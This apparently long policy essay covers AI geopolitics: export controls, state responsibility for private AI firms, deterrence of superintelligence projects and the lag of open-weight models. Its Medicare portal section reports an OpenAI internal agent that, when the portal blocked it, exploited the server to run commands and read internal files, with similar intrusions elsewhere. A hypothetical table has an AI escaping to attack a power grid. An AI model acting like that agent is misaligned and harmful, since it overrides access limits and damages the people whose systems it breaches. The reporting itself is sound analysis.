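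It is hard to believe that France would fire missiles at its American ally's data centres. The proposal cites Ukrainian strikes inside Russia as evidence that such attacks need not lead to nuclear war, but Ukraine was already fighting for its survival. Britain is in an even weaker position than France because its nuclear missiles come from a pool that the United States maintains. According to the proposal, France is unlikely to act before AI is doing much of AI research, and it is unclear whether the approach would do more good than harm.

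Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises middle powers to bargain for guaranteed access to frontier AI rather than build frontier models of their own, because catching up looks too hard. The United States needs their chips, machines and diplomatic support to stay ahead of China, so Forethought suggests they offer this help in return for access. It also advises them to host data centres, buy shares in AI companies and be prepared to turn to China if Washington refuses.

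A bargain like this could collapse once the United States had superintelligence and no longer needed help. As safeguards, Forethought suggests that allies could hold kill switches for American data centres, or that the superintelligence could be designed to refuse orders to crush other countries. The second safeguard works only if no American government can retrain or replace the system, and Forethought concedes that giving an AI that much independence might seem insane to the United States.

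Middle powers also have limited room to turn to China. Brookings notes that US export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, has never been free to sell them to China. Taiwan and South Korea also have strong positions in the supply chain, but both depend on American military protection. The states that could withhold the most are therefore among those that would be hurt most by doing so.

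Other advice aims at independence more than at deterrence. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four approaches:

| Approach | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands and chip-printing machines | Needs large investments and good guesses about future technology |
| Align with one superpower | The Emirates and the United States | Little room for manoeuvre if the patron's priorities change |
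| Share resources with other states | The EU | Needs trust and discipline, and still can't match the superpowers |
| Hedge by using several suppliers | Japan | Demands technical skill and may make every supplier suspicious |

Brookings favours a mixture it calls modular sovereignty. Middle powers would pool what needs scale, such as computing power and large training runs, and concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids and factories, where customers care who controls the system. Brookings opposes using lithography machines or memory chips as leverage, since this would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Forethought disagrees and wants middle powers to keep that threat in reserve.

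Which advice is better depends on what the superpowers do. Leicht argues that if AI becomes mainly a product to sell, middle powers can buy from both the United States and China. If the superpowers keep their best models as military secrets, middle powers will have to choose a patron and prove that they can guard what it gives them. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds South Korea, Singapore and India delaying commitments and aligning selectively, which is easier if AI is mainly a product to sell.

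### Cutting off chips and models

The United States moved closer to the second world in 2026. In June an export-control directive ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Brookings. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A company in an allied country could suddenly lose access even if its government had done nothing wrong. But the suspension also cut off Americans, so such orders will be clumsy to use until companies can check their users' nationality.

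The chip rule that the Commerce Department released on 16 November is more precise. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would reach MIRI's threshold for a ban in about two weeks, so a Chinese company could still reach it without its supplier needing a licence under this rule.

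Advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now need a licence even if no Chinese company will use them. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt and only have to report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Malaysian firm or a national AI project that wants its own chips therefore has to apply to the US government, while one that rents from an American cloud company is less affected. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* reports that Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months.

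The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. The operator of a foreign data centre needs US approval to start renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The US government had previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing power as a service, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that the Commerce Department may be claiming a power Congress has not clearly given it.

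Most of this is denial of supply, which works whether or not the target is afraid. But the rule also contains one conditional threat. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond by restricting imports or adding companies to its trade blacklist. This is deterrence without force, aimed at governments that host computing power rather than those trying to build superintelligence.

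Singapore and Malaysia responded cautiously. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore also began talks with Washington on keeping access for trusted users. Malaysia's trade minister told data-centre operators to comply. China reacted most sharply and threatened countermeasures, CNA reports.

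This is some evidence for the worry that Washington could deal with middle powers separately. It isn't a full test, because Singapore and Malaysia had no coalition to turn to and didn't want to shelter smuggling. They were defending a profitable industry, whereas a government that feared for its survival might accept much larger losses.

Joint projects could one day give such governments more to bargain with. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized economies could challenge the leaders by combining their talent and resources. Otherwise they must either depend on American or Chinese systems or avoid them and fall behind. Europe did this with Airbus, which had its own balance sheet and customers committed to buying its aircraft. It failed with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had many members but nobody responsible for delivering a product.

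Brookings suggests starting with a joint project around Noetra. Like Noetra, that project would depend on Nvidia chips, which would leave it exposed to American export controls. If the project came close enough to the frontier to worry the US government, the government could block further chip shipments long before it had to consider sabotage.

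## Holding states responsible for private AI firms

The United States can cut off a Japanese AI project's supply of chips, but China has no comparable leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic, which do not offer their models there. If China wanted one of their projects stopped, it could threaten the US government and leave Washington to deal with the company. Boaz Atzili and Wendy Pearlman named this strategy in *Triadic Deterrence* (2012). The three parties are the state making the threat, the host state, and the private group the host is supposed to restrain.

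The strategy works only if the host can control the company and would rather do so than accept the punishment. Suppose the host would lose 30 by trying to halt the project and 50 by being punished. If it is sure to succeed, it will halt the project. But if an attempt would succeed only half the time, and the foreign state punishes the host whenever the project continues, the host loses an average of 55 by trying. It does better to do nothing and lose 50.

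The foreign state can change this by punishing the host only for failing to try. The host then loses 30 if it tries and 50 if it doesn't, so it tries, although the project still survives half the time. Similarly, under international law, a state is rarely responsible for what a private company does, but it can be responsible for making too little effort to prevent the harm.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

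The main rules on legal attribution are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The commission is a UN body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but international courts often apply them as customary law, which binds states through their general practice. Three of them could cover a private AI firm:

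- Article 5 applies when a law gives a company governmental powers and the company is using them. Guards in a private prison are a standard example. An AI firm could qualify if a law authorised it to carry out cyberattacks for the government.
- Article 8 applies when a company acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 applies when a state acknowledges private conduct and adopts it as its own. Iran became responsible in this way for the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, after Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it.

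A government does not meet any of these conditions just by licensing, subsidising or owning a company, so a state investor's stake in a Chinese developer would not by itself make the developer's conduct an act of China.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set a demanding test of control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped to select their targets. The Court held that this support did not make the contras' abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed them. The United States was still responsible for its own acts, such as laying mines in Nicaraguan harbours.

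In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the ICJ declined in 2007 to use it for state responsibility. Under the stricter test, a military contract with OpenAI would not make the company's training runs acts of the United States. The government would have to direct the run or operation that broke the law. It would come closer to doing so if it took more control of AI projects once sabotage began, as Delaney expects it to.

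### The duty to prevent harm

States also have a duty of due diligence, which requires them to take reasonable steps to stop activities under their jurisdiction from causing serious harm abroad. A state that neglects this duty is responsible for its own failure, so nobody has to prove that it controlled the company.

The classic case concerned a private smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration. The tribunal ordered Canada to pay compensation and, in 1941, limited the smelter's emissions. It held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury.

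The *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949 extended the idea beyond pollution. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The ICJ could not establish who had laid them, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had given no warning. The Court said that control of territory doesn't by itself prove knowledge of what happens there, but it inferred Albania's knowledge from the close watch that Albania kept on the strait. A government that receives regular safety reports from an AI company would therefore find it harder to plead ignorance than one that receives none.

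In its climate opinion of July 2025, the ICJ applied due diligence to harm from many private sources. A state can be responsible for failing to regulate companies' greenhouse gas emissions, though the emissions themselves are not the wrongful act. The Court called for a stringent standard because the danger is serious, but allowed for differences in what states can do. The opinion is not binding and concerns the environment, but it supports the argument that a government aware of a grave risk from its AI companies cannot simply leave them to manage it.

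Governments disagree about whether the duty covers cyber operations. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but only as a voluntary norm. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by a group of international lawyers, treats a similar duty as binding. Most of the group thought a state must act against a harmful operation it knows about but need not monitor networks in advance. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan accept a binding duty. The United States and Britain said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established one.

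### One project, month by month

Imagine a private company that starts to automate its AI research. In the table, its government neither helps nor hinders the project until July.

| Month | Event | Is the company's conduct an act of the host state? | Has the host breached its own duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The project starts, and the host requires no assessment of the risks | No | Possibly, if the environmental duty to assess risks extends to AI |
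| March | Tests reveal that the system can attack foreign networks, and the company tells the government | No | Not yet, but the host now has to act |
| April | The host has had time to intervene and has done nothing | No | Yes, if failing to act is enough |
| June | The system escapes and shuts down part of another country's power grid | No | Yes, even if a breach requires actual harm |
| July | The host orders the company to keep the system inside the foreign grid | Yes, from July | Yes |

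The January entry relies on a 2015 case in which the ICJ found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road beside a border river without first assessing the road's environmental effects, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. An AI company's home government might have a similar duty, but no court has applied it to AI.

It is harder to judge whether the host was already in breach in April. Under Article 14 of the commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. The climate opinion treats due diligence as a duty of conduct, which supports finding a breach as soon as the host fails to take reasonable steps. The difference matters a great deal for superintelligence, because a foreign state that had to wait until June to claim a breach might have nothing left to protect.

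A host state in breach must stop the breach and repair the harm. If it refuses, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are proportionate responses that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a trade obligation. Countermeasures are a more credible threat than missile strikes because they are much less likely to start a war. But a state that takes them breaks the law itself if the host was not yet in breach. No court is likely to settle the matter in time. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction during the Nicaragua dispute, and China has no such acceptance in force.

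International law is least helpful against the danger that matters most in MAIM, which is that an AI project will make one state, such as the United States or China, dominant. If the project worked safely and put its host state far ahead of every rival, the host would probably have breached no legal obligation. In the Nicaragua judgment, the ICJ found no general rule limiting a state's armaments beyond the limits that the state has accepted. A rival would therefore have almost no legal case against such a project, though it could make a respectable one against an AI system that might escape.

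### What happens when states press hosts

Atzili and Pearlman tested the strategy on Israel's attempts to make its neighbours restrain armed groups. They found that pressure worked better against strong regimes than weak ones. By strength they meant political cohesion and working institutions, which a government needs to act against an armed group at home.

Syria had unstable governments in the 1960s, and Israeli reprisals failed to stop Palestinian raids from its territory. Hafez al-Assad's much stronger regime kept the Golan front largely quiet after 1974. In 1968 Israeli commandos destroyed about a dozen airliners at Beirut airport in reprisal for an attack on an Israeli plane. The Lebanese state was already weak and divided, and the raid deepened those divisions. A year later the government formally allowed Palestinian fighters to operate from southern Lebanon.

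This fits the example in which a host with only an even chance of success does nothing, and it suggests that punishment can make matters worse by lowering that chance. But the evidence comes mainly from one country's conflicts, and AI companies are easier to control than militias because they have bank accounts, offices and large electricity bills, and don't use armed force against the police. Pressure fails for a different reason when a group has no effective host.

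The best targets for this strategy are governments that have strong institutions but are vulnerable to foreign pressure. The United States and China have strong institutions, but they can also retaliate forcefully, which Syria could not do against Israel. Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates fit the description better, and Singapore's offer to help American officials check how companies there use their chips is consistent with this.

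Pakistan is a useful case because it had nuclear weapons and the United States needed its help. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A factory in Malaysia made parts, and intermediaries in Dubai shipped them. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a cargo on its way to Libya. Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and said his government had not authorised the sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

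Pakistan put Khan under house arrest but refused to let foreign investigators question him. The United States accepted this because it wanted Pakistani support in Afghanistan, and it named Pakistan a major non-NATO ally the same year. Pressure had helped close Khan's network, but only after the network had sold its designs, and Pakistan escaped serious punishment. A government that tolerated a dangerous AI project might expect similar leniency if its accuser needed something from it.

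The UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540 in April 2004. The resolution requires every state to outlaw private efforts to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials and exports. A state without the required controls is now in breach even if it did not know about a particular network. A similar resolution on AI might require licences for large training runs and prompt reports of accidents. It would end the doubt about April in the example, but the United States and China could each veto it. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 also cannot punish states, and many states have been slow to adopt all the controls.

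### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI system belonging to OpenAI, an American company, broke into an Australian government website, and Australia had to decide whom to hold responsible. On 18 June, OpenAI asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine in Australia. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

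The portal blocked its requests, but the agent found it could make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, with no account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The non-public material included aggregate health statistics and file names.

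OpenAI discovered the breach in August, during a review that followed its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox for security tips. Staff noticed the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of it after nine days. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a week before the email, as HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports.

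Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 24 September, Australian time. He said he had told Altman that both the delay and the manner of the notification were unacceptable (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He set up a taskforce to review the case and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

Altman declined to appear before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, instead. Kwon apologised and said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government sites, and had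 warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training, which had allowed it to report another breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations from its review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reports. Ministers will also consider a criminal offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but the police did not investigate whether it had, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

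Australia made no public claim against the United States. Albanese directed his complaint at OpenAI, and every measure he announced was domestic. MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says* reports that he met President Trump in New York the evening before his announcement but declined to say whether he had raised the breach. He may have complained in private.

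A legal claim would have been weak anyway. There is no sign that the US government instructed OpenAI or adopted the agent's conduct as its own, so the breach was not an act of the US state. A claim that the US failed in its duty of due diligence would require serious harm, and Albanese called the direct effects minor. There is also no evidence that the US government knew of the danger in June. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that OpenAI's agents had also broken into US government sites, including that of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A claim over a serious breach today would be stronger, because the US government could no longer say that it had no warning.

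Australia also had little need to go through Washington. OpenAI wants to do business in Australia, so the government could summon its executives and threaten it with future penalties. Pressing Washington might have been more trouble, since it had already criticised Australia's rules for technology companies, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But the stakes were small, since Australia wanted an apology and faster reporting, which OpenAI could provide without giving up a frontier project.

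### Could Washington or Beijing stop a project?

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary. It gives the government no power to stop a training run, even if another country asks it to.

The president has other powers, but none is clearly suited to closing a research project. The export-control order in June led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone, which suggests that the government can disrupt a company within days. Export controls can also reach work inside the United States, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee counts as an export, but a team with no foreign employees could continue. The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's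 other business, which is not the same as stopping its research.

A company could challenge an emergency order in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. But judges often defer to presidents on national security, and a company might obey rather than fight its own government. A determined president could therefore probably halt one project, but on uncertain legal grounds and with the risk of delay. Congress could remove that uncertainty by passing a law.

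The bigger obstacle is that a host state may be unwilling to halt a project. At the UN in September, Trump attacked calls to slow AI, FBC News reports. Suppose Washington thought that a project had a 10% chance of producing a lead worth 1,000. Halting it would mean giving up an expected gain of 100, twice the punishment that was enough to persuade the host in the earlier example. A Chinese threat would have to be very severe to outweigh that, and the more severe it was, the more reason Washington would have to doubt that China would carry it out.

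China's government has more control over its companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. In 2021 they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi within days of its listing in New York. Since 2023, companies have needed a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. Beijing could almost certainly halt a project it knew about, though it couldn't recall weights a company had already published.

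The trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, suggests how China might treat a foreign demand. Chinese suppliers shipped the drug to American buyers, and after Trump pressed Xi, China placed all fentanyl-type drugs under control in May 2019. Direct shipments to the United States fell sharply, but suppliers switched to selling the ingredients to Mexican drug producers. In August 2022, Beijing suspended anti-drug cooperation with the United States to protest US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It resumed cooperation in late 2023.

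China was therefore able to restrain private companies at another country's request, and it used that ability in bargaining. China lost little by giving up fentanyl exports but might lose a great deal by stopping a leading AI project. Either government would be more likely to agree to stop a project if it already feared the project was unsafe, or if the other government offered to stop a comparable one at the same time.

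## What measurements of open-weight models say about lost leverage

A government can halt a company's AI project while the company holds the only copy of the model. Once the company publishes the weights, nobody knows how many copies exist or who has them. A foreign state could bomb the developer's data centres the next day, and copies elsewhere would still run. The threat of an attack gives the developer a reason not to publish, but an attack after release would only punish the developer without stopping others from using the model.

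How much leverage a state loses this way depends on how good the published models are, how soon they match closed ones, and what people can do with them on the hardware they have.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

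This test is generous to open models. Epoch resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The true gap may be larger than the index shows. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. The index also leaves out some of the most capable closed models because their developers don't release them.

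In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open models with older closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The study measured only cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests.

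Newer estimates put the cyber lag at the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives one of the shortest estimates, using the Artificial Analysis index.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
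| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 only | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
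| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI's later estimate of the cyber lag is shorter than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch's estimate of the overall lag rose slightly, from three months to four. The tests differ too much to combine into one trend.

An average lag can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, found Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, significantly weaker than the latest closed ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on 41 tasks based on real software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

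### After an enforcer stops a closed project

Suppose a state disables a closed project on 1 January, when the project's model is four months ahead of the best open one. If open developers keep their pace, one of them will publish an equally good model around 1 May. The state will have accepted all the danger of a strike for a four-month delay.

The lag may be too short to justify a strike. If striking does the enforcer 50 units of harm and each month of delay brings it 10 units of benefit, a strike is worthwhile only if the lag is longer than five months. Some estimates in the table are above five months and others are below, so whether the threat is credible depends on which estimate is right and which ability the enforcer fears.

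Open models also limit the damage to the victim. Delaney's forecast for MAIM counted sabotage as serious if it set a project back by at least six months. But a company that lost all its weights could download the best open model and restart about four months behind where it had been. If open models raised the original challenger's payoff after a strike from 10 to 25, deterring it would require an 80% chance of a strike, up from two-thirds. This applies to sabotage of weights and software, since a company whose data centres were destroyed would still have to replace them.

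The four-month figure could understate the lag here. A project worth attacking would probably be ahead of anything its developer had released, which adds to the lag. Open developers may also learn from the closed models they are chasing, in which case losing the leader would slow them down. An open developer with the resources to catch up also has data centres of its own, so the enforcer could threaten it next. The enforcer would then face the whole field instead of one rival, with a new burden each time.

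### Running a model and training a better one

A parameter stored at four bits takes up half a byte, so a model with one trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes of memory. A standard server with eight 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, which is enough for the model and leaves some room for the text it is processing. At the 2025 prices mentioned earlier, the eight chips cost about $250,000. Storing each parameter at 16 bits would preserve slightly more accuracy but require four servers.

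*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives the size of GLM-5.2, a smaller model, as 753 billion parameters, which comes to about 377 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. The model uses only 40 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), so the server has to store all the parameters but does only as much arithmetic as it would for a much smaller model. Its licence allows commercial use.

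Even MIRI's strict draft agreement would let anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored, which is enough to run a model with two trillion parameters.

Users do not need to own a server. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' listed prices, compared with about $85 for the closed models. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier.

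Epoch estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. An eight-chip server running at 10^15 operations a second per chip would need 23 years to repeat that training. It would need about 260 years for GPT-5, though Epoch can only guess at the computation used to train that model. If the computation required for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, in three years the same server could train a model as capable as Kimi K2.5 in about 10 months, but frontier models would have advanced by then.

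Modifying a published model is much easier than training a new one. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI warns that people with the weights can often undo this training easily.

The difference between running and training a model is crucial for MAIM. A released model might be able to do the fully autonomous AI research that Hendrycks and Khoja want to forbid, but a group with one server could run few copies of it and test few of their ideas. An attempt to pull far ahead would probably still need a large data centre, which a rival could find and threaten, though nobody knows how large it would have to be. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), lists the computing power needed to reach key AI capabilities among the main open questions for international security, partly because it affects how fast those capabilities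 spread and how tempting pre-emption becomes.

### Pressure on publishers before release

The best time to stop a dangerous release is before it happens, and a few companies make most release decisions. The most direct evidence that these companies can hold back comes from Z.ai. In August 2026, it delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company used the time to strengthen safeguards and warn organisations about vulnerabilities, then published the weights.

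China's government has started to take more control. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Nine days later, Xi called for both open-source development and stronger control of risks. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) argues that Beijing wants both but has not yet decided how to balance them.

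On 16 October, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists three thresholds for restricted models:

- training that uses at least 10^26 operations;
- at least two trillion parameters;
- a place among the world's top ten on relevant rankings.

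Press accounts differ on whether a model must also have been trained on "important data", a broad category that Chinese regulators define by its relevance to security and stability. The first threshold would cover few Chinese models now, since it is about 17 times Epoch's figure for Kimi K2.5. The other two would cover more. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max have at least two trillion parameters.

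The draft still leaves room for open models. It exempts technology that is already public and promises simplified procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through online services. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies immediately had to start registering certain transfers of the listed technologies, while the government was still taking comments. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as showing that Beijing could cut off the supply if it chose.

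Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that by mid-November, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models before releasing them, and Alibaba had launched its latest flagship without publishing the weights. The timing suggests that government pressure works. Alibaba's decision is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, and a company may keep a model closed simply to earn more from it.

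No foreign threat appears to have caused these limits. China's commerce ministry cited the danger that non-state groups would use AI against critical infrastructure, which threatens China as much as anyone else. A foreign government that asked for similar limits would therefore be asking for something Beijing already had reasons to do. Asking Chinese companies to stop publishing competitive models altogether would meet much more resistance, because openness has won them users and trust around the world.

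The unilateralist's curse applies to publishing models as it does to strikes, so pressure also has to work on nearly every capable developer. If it works on each of five developers 90% of the time, and their decisions are independent, all five hold back only 59% of the time.

Publishers can also excuse a release by pointing to each other's models. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology. It found that an existing open model was already about as good, and concluded that the release would add little danger. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but if every developer compares its model only with the last one published, the danger can rise a long way through a series of small steps.

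### Distillation, chips and hosting

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said China's government was probably aware of the practice, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

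If the accusation is right, closed developers could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking the accounts involved, or by restricting their strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic already limit access to their most capable cyber models, and open models seem to trail further on cyber tasks than overall. The Decoder suggests distillation as one explanation for Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest exploits, since copying outputs may teach easier skills better than harder ones. This evidence is only suggestive, and no published measurement shows how much the lag would grow if distillation stopped.

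Chip controls have a clearer mechanism but a mixed record. They limit how many large models a developer can train and how many experiments it can run. Even so, almost six months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it on Epoch's index with about an eleventh of the estimated training computation. So far, scarce chips seem to have delayed Chinese open developers by months rather than years. The controls do even less to stop people running a finished model. A Chinese company can rent about 750 H100s abroad without triggering the new US licence requirement, enough to fill more than 90 eight-chip servers.

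Governments can also press the companies that host and sell models. The US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. The secretary signed the order in July 2026, and the government published it on 20 October. It also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Agencies can apply for exceptions, and national security systems have separate rules.

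The order will probably reduce DeepSeek's use in those agencies, but it was not designed to stop the models from spreading. The department said it worried that data would reach China and that the software might contain malware or other flaws. Private companies and individuals in the United States can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). American cloud companies also sell access to Chinese open models. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that Amazon made GLM-5.3 generally available to its cloud customers in October, the month Washington published the DeepSeek order.

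A broader ban on hosting would be more useful as a threat before a model's release than as a remedy afterward. Z.ai wants American cloud customers, so the prospect of losing them might persuade it to test a model for longer or leave out a dangerous ability. After release, a ban would inconvenience ordinary users the most, because a criminal group or foreign intelligence service that already had the weights could run them on its own server.

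### Fear of misuse and fear of monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that open weights make powerful AI more accessible to terrorists and other dangerous users. Their argument depends on fairly specific abilities, such as finding software flaws or helping someone make a biological weapon. A model does not have to be at the frontier to have these abilities, and one server may be enough to run it.

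Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers have already used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. In October 2026, Epoch showed that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. Defenders can respond by delivering fixes faster. Kimi K3's failure on the hardest exploits suggests that, in mid-2026, open models were more dangerous to slow or poorly protected organisations than to well-defended ones. These cyber findings do not carry over to biology, which AISI did not test.

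However, diffusion could weaken a motive for preventive attack, the fear that a rival will monopolize superintelligence. A rival's success would be less frightening if every state could expect an equivalent model within months. In the earlier example, a leading state would strike an entrant whose chance of success exceeded 5%. If diffusion cut the leading state's possible loss from 1,000 to 200, that threshold would rise to 25%.

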